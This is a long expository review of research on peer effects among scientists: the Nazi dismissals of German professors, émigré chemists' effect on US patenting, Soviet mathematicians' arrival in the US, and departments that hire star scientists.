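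Waldinger looks for peer effects in three groups of colleagues. The largest is the department, such as all the physicists at Göttingen. The second is the people within a department who share a specialism, such as theoretical physics, and these groups averaged 3.5 people. The third is coauthors, most of whom worked at other universities.

All three circles contain only people with the right to lecture. About 76% of chemistry papers had more than one author, but only 12% had a coauthor on the teaching staff of any German university. Many of the other coauthors were assistants and doctoral students. The data therefore omit most of a professor's closest daily collaborators, and the study can only measure how professors affected other professors.

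The dismissals serve as instrumental variables, as in the study of doctoral students, but now for the number and average quality of a professor's colleagues. The outcome is what the remaining professors published a year later. A department that lost only below-average people counts as unchanged in quality, though counting such losses as an improvement does not alter the results.

### How large an effect the study can exclude

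The table gives the published article's estimates as reproduced in 小野塚 (2012), *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a review in a Japanese labour journal. Peer quality is one unit higher when the work a colleague publishes in an average year eventually attracts one more citation. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

| Subject | Change in papers per year for one more unit of peer quality | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Average papers per year, 1925–32 |
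|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | −0.054 | 0.035 | −0.12 to 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Chemistry | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.04 to 0.02 | 1.69 |
| Mathematics | −0.022 | 0.026 | −0.07 to 0.03 | 0.33 |

All three estimates are slightly negative, so if anything professors with better colleagues published less. The number of colleagues made no clear difference either.

Waldinger illustrates these intervals with an average physics department that loses an average Nobel laureate, which would lower its peer quality by almost exactly one unit. With 95% confidence, he can rule out a loss of more than 0.0017 papers a year for each remaining physicist, which is practically nothing. In chemistry, he can rule out a loss of more than 0.05 papers, or 3% of average output.

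The figure for physics makes the study look more precise than it is. The estimate is a gain of 0.030 papers, with a standard error of 0.016, and the interval excludes almost any loss only because the estimate is positive. If the estimate had been zero with the same standard error, the interval would have included a loss of about 0.03 papers per physicist, or 6%. Across the dozen physicists left in the department, that loss would nearly equal the output of one average physicist.

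The evidence that the professors who stayed were unaffected is weakest in mathematics. After the loss of one of the twenty most-cited mathematicians, the study can rule out a fall of more than 0.054 papers a year, or 16% of the average, but not one of 5 to 8%, which is what coauthors lose when a star dies. The contrast between doctoral students in mathematics, who suffered badly, and their professors, who apparently did not, is therefore less sharp than the two headline results suggest.

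One result in the appendix of the working paper points the other way. Waldinger re-ran the analysis with a Poisson model, which suits counts of papers better because many professors published nothing in a given year. In that version, each dismissed mathematician reduced the number of papers published by remaining colleagues by about 16%, a statistically significant effect. This may be a fluke, since the table contains many estimates and the corresponding effect on citation-weighted output is not significant. It would also imply an implausible collapse at Göttingen, which lost ten mathematicians.

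Colleagues in the same specialism should matter more than the department as a whole, and the best evidence on them comes from chemistry. The working paper rules out a gain of more than 0.007 papers a year for each unit of peer quality within a specialism. Chemists' papers attracted about ten citations each, so an extra paper a year from every colleague equals roughly ten units and could have added at most about 0.07 papers a year to a chemist's own output. The study of French economists put the same effect at 0.30. The conversion is rough, but not rough enough to explain so wide a gap. The limit for physics is several times looser. Mathematics has no usable estimate, because most mathematicians worked in several specialisms and the dismissals did not predict who lost which peers.

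### Other reasons for finding nothing

The dismissals disrupted the affected departments and probably left the remaining professors with more teaching. As Waldinger points out, both should have reduced output and made peer effects look larger than they were. Finding no evidence of peer effects is therefore more convincing here than it would be in an experiment without these problems.

Some changes could have offset a loss and hidden it. Professors might have worked harder to win the vacant chairs, but the dismissals did not change their chances of promotion. The government might have given more money to departments with many loyal Nazis. In November 1933, 839 professors signed a public declaration of support for Hitler, but departments with dismissals had no more signatories than others. Research grants did not compensate the damaged departments either, and physicists who had lost strong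 colleagues were less likely to receive a grant.

The professors who stayed might also have taken over the laboratories of those who had gone. Waldinger replies that theoretical physicists need no laboratory, and that the results for them are similar. But the sample has only 50 theoretical physicists, and the standard error is more than twice as large as for physicists in general, so this check could easily have missed an effect. The results for mathematicians are slightly better evidence against this explanation.

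The physics data also omit *Zeitschrift für Physik* because the citation database does not cover it after 1927. The journal published Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that year and printed about 700 papers in 1930. If physicists published fewer papers there after losing a colleague, the study would not detect it. The chemistry data have no comparable gap, which is another reason to give the chemistry results more weight.

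Waldinger offers two explanations for the lack of local effects: the professors were already established, and German science was so well connected that it hardly mattered whether the scientists they needed worked in the same place. Scientists wrote to each other constantly and met at conferences. When Niels Bohr lectured in Göttingen for two weeks in 1922, Arnold Sommerfeld came from Munich and Paul Ehrenfest from Leiden.

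### Coauthors

The working papers seem to support this explanation. Waldinger reports that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a professor's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Only one of the remaining mathematicians had lost a coauthor, so there is no estimate for mathematics.

These percentages come from an equation with two parts. The first measures how much worse professors did when the coauthors they lost were more highly cited. Its coefficient is −0.128 (standard error 0.047) in physics and −0.165 (0.037) in chemistry. For a professor and coauthor who were equally productive, the physics coefficient corresponds to a loss of about 13%. The second part measures the effect of losing a coauthor, regardless of quality, and the percentages exclude it because it is not statistically significant. In physics its coefficient is +8.4 (standard error 8.6), while the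 average physicist's yearly score was about 5. Taken literally, the two parts together predict that physicists who lost an average coauthor published more. The physics data do show, however, that losing an excellent coauthor was worse than losing a mediocre one. The chemistry data are more consistent with a real loss, though chemists who lost coauthors had already been declining slightly before 1933.

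Waldinger also finds that only recent partnerships mattered. The table shows the effect of the lost coauthor's quality on citation-weighted output, with standard errors in brackets.

| Last joint paper | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Within about four years of the dismissals | −0.126 (0.040) | −0.163 (0.047) |
| Earlier | 0.118 (0.440) | 0.069 (0.068) |

Recent partnerships clearly mattered more than older ones in chemistry, but in physics the estimate for older partnerships is so imprecise that they could have mattered more than recent ones.

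The losses remain when joint papers are excluded, which suggests that the professors lost more than the dismissed coauthor's help on those papers. The loss in chemistry becomes larger (−0.286), although excluding joint papers should normally make it smaller.

The study of American life scientists who died suddenly found no clear sign that recent coauthors lost more than others, which Waldinger calls surprising. This may not conflict with the German result, because the American estimate is imprecise enough to allow a moderate extra loss for recent coauthors. The events also differed. When a scientist dies, everyone who relied on their new ideas loses something, including people who last wrote with them a decade earlier. Most of the dismissed Germans went on working abroad, and former partners could still read their papers. Those partners lost personal contact, which would matter mainly to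 people who were still working together. This also fits the timing, since output recovered within a few years in Germany, as it might if professors found new partners, but did not recover after the American deaths.

The published article appears to have dropped the coauthor results. Its abstract mentions only local peers. 小野塚 describes the article's estimates in some detail but reports none for coauthors, and uses the American study to represent coauthor effects. The reason may have been innocent, such as a wish to shorten the paper, but the 13% and 16.5% are best treated as provisional figures from a draft.

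### Departments over fifty years

The study of individual professors ends in 1938. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, follows whole departments until 1980 and compares the loss of scientists in the 1930s with the destruction of university buildings by bombing in the Second World War.

| Loss | Immediate fall in the department's output | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Persisted until 1980 |
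| 10% of its facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | Did not persist |

If departments' output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would move it to about the 48th.

Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. On the same bell curve, a department in the middle would fall to between the 24th and the 5th percentile. One person was about 8% of an average physics department, so at the general rate, losing one would reduce output by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Stars therefore seem to account for a large part of the damage.

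The comparison between scientists and buildings presumably overstates the harm of losing 10% of a typical staff, because the government dismissed many of the best scientists, especially in physics and mathematics, rather than a random 10%. The figures also do not show whether a university should spend its next million on people or laboratories, because 10% of the staff and 10% of the buildings do not cost the same.

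### How a department declines when its professors do not

Peer effects aren't necessary to explain the short-run fall, because a department's output is the sum of what its members publish and drops when a prolific member leaves. Vacancies made the fall worse. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were empty, when normal retirements would have left two or three.

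The long-run fall needs another explanation, since most of the scientists dismissed in 1933 would have retired well before 1980. *Bombs, brains, and science* attributes the fall to recruitment. After losing its best scientists, a department hired less distinguished people than it otherwise would have, and the quality of its hires never recovered.

A hypothetical department with ten posts shows how the two studies fit together. One member is a star who writes six papers a year, and the other nine write two each.

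| Stage | Papers per year by each of the original nine | Papers per year by the department |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | 2 | 24 |
| The star has gone and the post is vacant | 2 | 18 |
| An ordinary professor fills the post | 2 | 20 |
| All ten have retired, and their successors write 1.5 each | – | 15 |

The nine professors each still write two papers a year, so a study of them would find no effect. A study of the whole department would find an immediate loss of six papers and an eventual loss of nine, assuming the department would otherwise have kept attracting people as good as its original staff.

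Hiring might suffer for several reasons. Good candidates may want to join a department with famous members, even if those colleagues would not make them more productive. Professors also choose their new colleagues, and strong scientists may be better judges of talent or have wider contacts. The loss of a laboratory to bombing does not affect the quality of its replacement in this way, and a university with enough money can rebuild it to the old standard or better. Poorer training of doctoral students may also have contributed, by reducing the supply of good mathematicians in the next generation.

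The evidence that hiring got worse is stronger than the evidence that worse hiring was the original cause of the decline. A department that lost standing or money for any other reason would also have struggled to recruit. The affected departments had been unusually good in the 1920s, and such departments tend to fall back towards the average over half a century anyway. War, the division of Germany and the expansion of its universities all came between the dismissals and 1980. The long-run estimate is sound only if these events would have affected damaged and undamaged departments alike, which is a much stronger assumption over fifty years than over five.

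### Papers lost to departments and papers lost to science

*Bombs, brains, and science* estimates that, by 1980, the affected departments had published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals because of the dismissals. The dismissed scientists wrote only 1,181. About seven-eighths of the estimated loss is therefore work that other people would have done in those departments.

Much of that work may have been done somewhere else. Suppose a mathematician who will write 40 papers joins Munich, which lost no mathematicians, instead of Göttingen, which no longer has anyone worth joining. Göttingen's total falls by 40 and Munich's rises by 40, so Germany loses nothing. But the gap between the two departments widens by 80 papers, and in a difference-in-differences comparison all 80 would count as Göttingen's loss. How much of the 9,576 arises this way depends on how many good recruits went to undamaged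 departments instead, and how many left Germany, left science or never received the training they needed.

For the same reason, the figure is a poor measure of what the world lost. Many of the 1,181 papers came from émigrés who continued their research outside Germany. The damage to Germany's standing may also have been smaller than popular accounts suggest. Waldinger cites the economist Bruce Weinberg's finding that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

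This difference between a department's interests and those of science explains why the two studies seem to recommend opposite policies. In the 2009 working paper, Waldinger concludes that bringing established researchers together is not a useful way to raise total output, and that funding conferences and collaboration between universities would probably do more. In a summary of the later study for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, he suggests that a university or country that wants more research may do well to spend on attracting excellent scientists. A university that hires a star gets the star's papers and perhaps better recruits, even if its existing professors gain nothing. Much of this gain is a loss to the universities that would otherwise have had the star and those recruits.

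### Whether 1930s Germany is a guide to the present

Waldinger argues that German science in this period was already modern, since researchers published in refereed journals, went to conferences and moved between universities. Germany was also the leading country in these subjects. Scientists at its universities won 27% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and 42% of those in chemistry between 1910 and 1940. If working near brilliant people helps, the effect should have been visible there. He adds that local colleagues probably matter even less today because travel and communication are far cheaper, and that coauthors probably matter more because teams have grown.

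Larger teams could equally make local colleagues *more* important. German professors in all three subjects seldom wrote papers with other professors at their own university. Where scientists now run projects with colleagues in the same building, losing one of them might do damage that could hardly have occurred in 1933. 小野塚 similarly notes that nobody knows how much the German professors interacted, and that universities that gave their researchers more chances to meet might see a different result. The same review notes that the article gives its short time span as a possible reason for finding no effect. Professors may retain what they learned from a colleague for more than five years.

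The political setting may also have led the study to understate what colleagues are usually worth. Its comparison of professors who lost colleagues with those who kept them covers 1934 to 1938, under a dictatorship. If people everywhere had become wary of talking freely, professors who kept their colleagues would have gained less from them than in normal times. Prejudice before 1933 could have had a similar effect if professors had already been avoiding Jewish colleagues. Waldinger thinks this unlikely in most cases, because professors often did not know that a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. That argument is more convincing for Christians of partly Jewish descent than for scientists whom everyone knew to be Jewish.

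The finding about buildings is probably the hardest to apply to science today. According to the summary for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, science now depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Destroying a tenth of a modern physics laboratory could do more harm than bombing a tenth of a physics institute did in the 1940s, though the same damage to a mathematics department would do about as little harm as it did then.

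Ukraine has recently lost both scientists and university buildings. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. If the German pattern holds, the universities will recover from the damage to their buildings well before they recover from the loss of scientists. But Ukrainian scientists abroad can still talk to their colleagues every day and may return after the war, whereas the scientists who left Germany in 1933 could hardly work with their old colleagues.

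## Arrivals of émigré scientists in the United States

Two waves of immigration show what happened when able scientists arrived, rather than died or were dismissed. After chemists who had fled the Nazis reached the United States, American inventors patented much more in the émigrés' research fields. After Soviet mathematicians arrived in the early 1990s, Americans who worked on similar topics published less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because there is no evidence in either case that the Americans already in those fields gained on average.

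### Chemists from Germany and Austria

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) starts from a list of 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed 93 of them between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues use the US patent office's classes of invention, such as electrolysis, to identify each chemist's areas of research. The 535 chemists held US patents in 166 classes, and the émigrés held patents in 60 of these. They then measure the number of patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

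| Patents by American inventors, per class and year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 other classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference between the two changes is about 108 patents a year, or 75 (standard error 19) after controlling for foreigners' patents, the age of each class and agreements between firms to pool their patents. The smaller estimate is 31% of the average in the comparison classes, the same figure Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) give in the published article.

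The émigrés may have chosen patent classes that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore use the pre-1933 patents of all dismissed chemists, wherever they later went, as an instrumental variable. A class with such a patent was 33.9 percentage points more likely to become an émigré class, and American inventors obtained 57.8 more patents a year in it after 1933. Dividing 57.8 by 0.339 gives an effect of about 170 patents a year, or 71%.

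Moser and colleagues suggest that this estimate is larger because of prejudice. If employers kept émigrés out of the most promising work, a simple comparison would understate their influence. Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish. But the larger estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 118%, so its difference from 31% could easily be due to chance.

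The émigré classes did not pull ahead of other classes before 1933, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. The gap was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when most of the émigré professors were near or past retirement. This delay makes sense if the professors mainly influenced younger people, but other causes could also have contributed over those decades. When Moser and colleagues allow each class its own trend, the estimates based on dismissed chemists' fields become smaller and less precise, and they accept that the main estimates may be too high.

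Such a large effect is also hard to attribute to so few people. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes over 38 years comes to roughly 170,000, counting a patent twice if it belongs to two classes. Only 13 of the émigré professors held any US patents, 157 in all. Moser and colleagues reply that a larger group of refugees probably worked in the same fields as the professors. They traced 62 younger chemists who left Germany, 34 of them for the United States, and most of this group's patents fell in the same classes. If that is right, the 31% measures the effect of a larger community of chemists.

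### Who did the additional inventing

Moser and colleagues also followed 210,410 Americans who had obtained a patent before 1933. If émigré classes made up 10 percentage points more of an inventor's patents, that inventor's chance of patenting in a given year fell by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.22 points with the instrumental variable. These declines are not trivial, since the typical chance after 1933 was only 1.4%. But they depend on how the analysis adjusts for the stage of each inventor's career, and they disappear without that adjustment. The test is also crude, because three-quarters of these inventors had only one patent before 1933. It provides only weak evidence that established inventors patented less, and no sign that they patented more.

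Newcomers account for the growth. After 1933, about 58 more Americans a year patented for the first time in each émigré class than expected from the comparison classes, an increase of 35%. About 44 of the 58 had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues infer that total invention rose, since these people had not switched from other areas of chemistry. However, some of them would presumably have done other useful work instead, perhaps outside the 166 classes.

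Émigrés could have drawn Americans into their fields by working with them. Arnold Weissberger, for example, failed to find a university post in Britain and went to Kodak in Rochester, where he patented with an American colleague. The 47 Americans who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards, of which only 134 were joint patents with émigrés. These totals suggest that collaborators learned something lasting, but they are weak evidence that the collaboration caused the increase. People who share a patent are active inventors, and there is no comparison group of similar chemists who never met an émigré.

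### Soviet mathematicians

Soviet and Western mathematics had been diverging for decades. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, among other things, and Soviet mathematicians then published almost entirely in the Soviet Union. By the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. Almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their topics with Soviet competition in mind.

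*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) counts 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who came to the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans already there. They also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know about it. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

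Borjas and Doran rank 63 fields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers. Émigrés came to write about 12% of American papers in the ten most Soviet fields, and less than 4% in the ten most American. To measure how exposed each American was, they compare the person's mix of topics before 1990 with the Soviet mix. One of their three measures is

similarity = 1 − ½ Σⱼ |aⱼ − sⱼ|

where *aⱼ* is the share of the American's papers in field *j* and *sⱼ* is the share of Soviet papers in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Soviet work is 60% differential equations, 30% probability and 10% statistics. An American who divides papers equally between probability and statistics differs by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, so the similarity is 0.4.

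The other measures are a correlation between the two mixes and an index of how heavily the Soviets worked in the American's fields. The table compares complete overlap with no overlap, as measured by the correlation, and gives standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome for Americans after 1992 | Effect of complete overlap |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | −0.133 (0.036) |
| Citations to each year's papers | −19.6 (1.6) |
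| Chance of having changed institution | +17 percentage points (2.5) |
| Rate of ceasing to publish | About 50% higher |
| The same, for those with under 10 years' experience | About three times as high |

The estimate in the first row amounts to a loss of 2.2 papers over 17 years, which Borjas and Doran describe as a third of the average American's output. The typical loss was smaller, because hardly anyone had complete overlap. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average among American doctoral advisers was 0.09. A correlation of 0.09 implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%.

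The decline in citations is clear on all three measures of overlap, and the decline in the number of papers is clear on two. Both declines remain when Borjas and Doran account for changes over time within each field, so a general loss of interest in Soviet-style topics is unlikely to explain them. The quarter of Americans with the highest correlation also wrote about 18% fewer papers in the top 10% by citations, while the quarter with the lowest had no clear change. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés seem to have avoided this loss but did not produce more top papers. They were few (2.8%) and had not been chosen at random.

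### What happened to junior mathematicians

Junior mathematicians suffered most. At institutions that later hired an émigré, those who had first published after 1980 were about 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while older ones were not. Those who left these institutions also moved to far less productive ones. Some of this may have had other causes. A university might have hired an émigré because a junior mathematician had failed to get tenure, and almost any move from an elite university is a move down. But even within the same institution, people with complete overlap were 12 percentage points more likely to leave than people with none.

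Students of the émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though this may be partly because good advisers attract good students. Students whose American advisers had research interests similar to those of Soviet scientists published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student gained only 0.007 papers a year from the first effect, because just 3% of students had an émigré adviser, and lost 0.038 from the second. This loss is uncertain, because the estimate falls by more than half, and is no longer clearly different from zero, when they compare students of the same adviser before and after 1992.

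### Whether American mathematics grew

Borjas and Doran estimated what American mathematicians would have published without the Soviet arrivals by projecting each person's output from their career up to 1991. The groups below are based on how similar each mathematician's work was to Soviet work.

| Papers per year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
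| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The total number of papers is 236 below the prediction, with a standard error of 190. A different calculation for 1992 to 2008 puts the total 284 above the prediction, with a standard error of 167. By both calculations, the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote.

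The most exposed American mathematicians published over 1,000 fewer papers a year than expected, a shortfall nearly three times the émigrés' own output in the United States. One-for-one replacement by émigrés cannot explain the whole shortfall. Mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union also began to compete for space in Western journals. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses tended to be larger where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians already shared journals with foreigners. But ten countries is a small sample, and the pattern is weaker across 26. Israel took in 122 émigrés when it had only about 1,000 mathematicians, yet its estimated loss is smaller than the American one and not distinguishable from zero.

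### Rivals, colleagues and collaborators

The American results mostly concern people who worked on the same topics as the émigrés, so they are little help in judging the value of having an émigré in one's own department. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran study the 11,173 mathematicians who stayed behind and separately measure the effects of losing rivals, department colleagues and coauthors.

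Able people were more likely to leave, and their departures may have been related to how well their colleagues were doing. Borjas and Doran therefore use the share of each person's peers who had Jewish surnames as an instrumental variable. Mathematicians with such names were more than twice as likely to emigrate (17.4% versus 7.8%), partly because of Soviet anti-Semitism and partly because Israel welcomed them. The table shows the effect of losing a further 10% of each kind of peer. The average mathematician who stayed had published about 0.8 papers a year.

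| Peers who left | Change in papers per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +0.056 | 0.029 |
| Colleagues in the same department | +0.043 | 0.037 |
| Coauthors | −0.006 | 0.017 |
| Coauthors, for the 5% of mathematicians with the best coauthors | −0.064 | 0.019 |

Soviet scientists who stayed behind benefited when their rivals emigrated. The estimate in the table is only borderline significant, but the effect is much clearer for papers in leading journals, so the gain did not come only from extra room in Russian journals. Borjas and Doran think that the departures also freed research posts, for which Soviet scientists often waited years.

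Losing department colleagues did not detectably reduce mathematicians' output, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4%. This agrees with Waldinger's finding for German professors in a different period. Only mathematicians with excellent coauthors lost output, about 8% for every 10% of their coauthors who left, and they also wrote fewer papers that had no émigré coauthors. In an article for VoxEU, Borjas and Doran conclude that policy should focus on collaboration. Since losing an average coauthor made no difference, their evidence supports this only for collaboration with very good people.

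The estimated effect of losing coauthors could be exaggerated. People's locations in the data come from their papers, so anyone who emigrated and stopped publishing counts as having stayed. If Jewish mathematicians often worked together, some who seem to have stopped publishing after losing Jewish coauthors may have emigrated too. That would not easily explain why output fell only among people with excellent coauthors.

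### Why the two arrivals had different results

The results differ partly because the studies count different people. The chemistry study finds growth because it includes Americans who entered the émigrés' fields later. The totals for mathematics cover only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, so they omit anyone the Soviets inspired to take up the subject. Moser and colleagues consider their finding about established inventors consistent with the results for mathematicians.

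Other researchers, however, responded differently to the two groups of émigrés. In *Cognitive Mobility*, a companion paper, Borjas and Doran find that American mathematicians moved away from fields that received many émigrés, whereas the émigré chemists' fields attracted researchers. The obvious explanation is that mathematics had less room to expand. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell slightly at the leading departments. Federal funding for university mathematics declined a little during the decade. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

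The patent office does not limit the number of patents it grants, and firms can hire more chemists if their inventions sell. Patents by Americans in the 166 classes rose from an average of 193 per class per year before 1933 to 263 afterwards. This suggests that the industry was expanding, but Moser and colleagues do not measure jobs or research budgets, so this is an inference. A few dozen émigré chemists spread over 60 classes also put less pressure on established researchers than hundreds of émigré mathematicians concentrated in a few fields.

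The results also depend on which outcome is measured. If journals do not add pages, the number of papers cannot rise much, however good the newcomers are. Borjas and Doran accept that slightly more interesting theorems may have replaced others, though the increase in citations could easily be due to chance. Patents have no such limit, but a firm may file more of them without learning more. Moser and colleagues still find a 34% increase when they weight patents by later citations, so trivial patents do not explain the rise.

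Research on more recent immigration has produced mixed results. Moser and colleagues cite Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle, who found signs that educated immigrants increase patenting by natives across American states, and William Kerr and William Lincoln, who found no significant effect across cities. The replication data for the chemistry result are public, so economists who doubt it can test it.

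In the simple model of spillovers and competition, posts and funding eventually grow with the number of researchers, and the early loss turns into a gain. In American mathematics, posts and funding did not grow, and the fall in citations was larger after 2000 than in the 1990s. The net gain from bringing able people into a field with fixed posts and funding is therefore their work minus the work that the people they displace would have done. Suppose ten immigrants who each write three papers a year take posts from ten juniors who would each have written one. The field gains 20 papers a year, or fewer if the juniors would have become more productive. If ten new posts came with the immigrants, the field would gain 30.

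## Departments that hire a star

The émigrés came to the United States because of events abroad, but departments choose whom they hire, which makes the effects of a hire harder to measure. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) find that output per scientist in evolutionary biology departments rises by 46% after a star arrives, excluding the star's own papers. On average, the scientists already there do not become more productive, and most of the increase comes from the people the department hires next.

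### How the study works

The study begins with 15,256 articles in the four main society journals of evolutionary biology and the 149,947 articles they cite. In effect, a paper earns its authors one point each time one of the four journals cites it within five years. A department consists of everyone at a university who publishes in this area, including people who officially belong to another department, such as statistics. The sample covers 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008.

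Agrawal and colleagues define a star as someone whose accumulated points are in the top 10% when they move. Stars earn about 15 points a year, compared with 2.4 for other scientists. Only the first star to arrive from 1985 onwards counts, and scientists who become stars without moving do not count as arrivals, so a leading department may already have had several eminent members. By this definition 106 departments gained a star and 34 did not. The main equation is

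expected output = exp(α × after arrival + β × log of number of scientists + year effect + department effect)

where α measures the change after a star arrives. A second version replaces "after arrival" with a separate term for each year from ten years before the arrival to eight years after it. The resulting event-study graph shows how far output in each year differs from output in the year just before the star came. Without the star's papers, the line is roughly flat for the ten years before the arrival, starts to rise about two years after it, and stays high until the graph ends. The quality of new recruits, measured by the points they had earned before joining, rises from the first year after the arrival.

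### Where the extra output comes from

*Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014), an earlier version of the study, gives the clearest breakdown. It covers 255 departments, of which 178 gained a star. Total output rose by 54% after a star arrived, or by 48% without the star's own papers. After also controlling for the number of scientists, the increase was 26%, which the paper divides between incumbents and recruits. The table combines this division with the effects of the two adjustments, for a department that earned 31 points a year before the star came.

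| Source of the increase | Points per year | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| The star's own papers | 1.8 | 11% |
| More scientists in the department | 6.8 | 41% |
| Incumbents who work on related topics | 0.7 | 4% |
| Incumbents who work on other topics | 0 | 0% |
| Better recruits on related topics | 3.0 | 18% |
| Better recruits on other topics | 4.3 | 26% |
| Total | 16.6 | 100% |

These figures are rough, and Agrawal and colleagues call their part of the calculation crude. The figures probably understate the star's share. In the raw averages, the arriving star earns the department nearly 10 points a year, but the regression gives more weight to large departments, where one person's papers matter less.

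Growing departments can afford to hire stars, so the second row may not show an effect of the star. In the published version, when Agrawal and colleagues allowed each department its own trend, the number of scientists did not increase after a star arrived.

The last row is what remains after subtracting everything else. The direct estimate for all scientists on unrelated topics is smaller, at 3.1 points, and not clearly different from zero. The evidence that the recruits had stronger records is better. In the published study, their average quality rose by 64%. But any second or third star a department hired counts as a recruit, so a few eminent people may account for part of this increase.

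### Incumbents on related and unrelated topics

The published estimate for incumbents as a group is a fall of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 24% to a rise of 17%. The estimate is no evidence of a gain, but the interval includes gains as large as the 5 to 8% that coauthors lose when a star dies. The comparison is also weaker than the one for whole departments, because the 34 departments without a star have no "incumbents" in the study's sense and so cannot serve as controls.

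Agrawal and colleagues argue that the average combines a gain for some incumbents with a loss for others. They count incumbents as related to the star if they had cited the star's work before the star arrived. Only 9% of incumbents had done so.

| Change after a star arrives | Related to the star | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Output of incumbents | +96% | −16% |
| Quality of recruits | +417% | +53% |

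Related incumbents had been producing very little, so their 96% gain is small in absolute terms. Spread over all the incumbents in a department, it is about 0.12 points per person a year, while the fall among the unrelated is about 0.3. That fall is not statistically significant, and in the 2014 version it was only 2%. It is therefore much less certain that the star harms unrelated colleagues than that related ones benefit. In the 2014 version, the benefit to related incumbents was temporary and peaked four years after the star arrived.

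A simple model explains why unrelated colleagues might lose. Let A₁ be the department's accumulated knowledge in the star's area and A₂ its knowledge in other areas. The output of a scientist in the star's area is

P₁ = λ₁ × A₁^θ₁₁ × A₂^θ₁₂

where λ₁ is the scientist's own ability and the two exponents measure how much each kind of local knowledge helps. Scientists in other areas have a similar equation with exponents θ₂₁ and θ₂₂. If the star increases A₁ by a fraction *s*, output rises by about *s* × θ₁₁ for related incumbents and *s* × θ₂₁ for unrelated ones. With invented values of *s* = 0.3, θ₁₁ = 0.4 and θ₂₁ = 0.1, these gains are 12% and 3%.

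The department also has a fixed number of posts to fill. A star makes it more attractive to all candidates, but especially to those in the star's area, so more of the posts go to that area. Unrelated incumbents end up with better but fewer new colleagues in their own area, so they can lose more than the 3% they gained.

Much of the related incumbents' gain comes from writing papers with the star. When Agrawal and colleagues control for the number of collaborations, the estimated effect on related incumbents falls by more than half and is no longer significant. They count joint papers with the star as part of the colleagues' output, which the studies of deaths and dismissals do not. They reason that a colleague who spends time on a joint paper would otherwise have written something else, and they get similar results when they divide the credit for each paper among its coauthors. Even so, we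 cannot tell from the 96% gain whether related colleagues do better work on their own.

### Colleagues who lose resources

A star may also take money, staff or attention that would otherwise go to colleagues. In *Starstruck* (2018), Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro study securities analysts whose firms hired a new analyst between 1996 and 2007. They measure the newcomer's status by past appearances in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking. The higher the newcomer's status, the more the profitability of the incumbents' stock recommendations fell. The drop was smaller for incumbents who had high status themselves.

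Prato and Ferraro think the newcomers share too little knowledge to make up for the resources they take. According to IESE Insight's *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company*, an article from Ferraro's business school, star scientists may be different because publications measure their ability more objectively than a magazine ranking does. That is plausible, but a study of analysts cannot test it. Firms may hire a famous analyst when their existing team has begun to struggle, which would make the newcomer look more harmful than they are.

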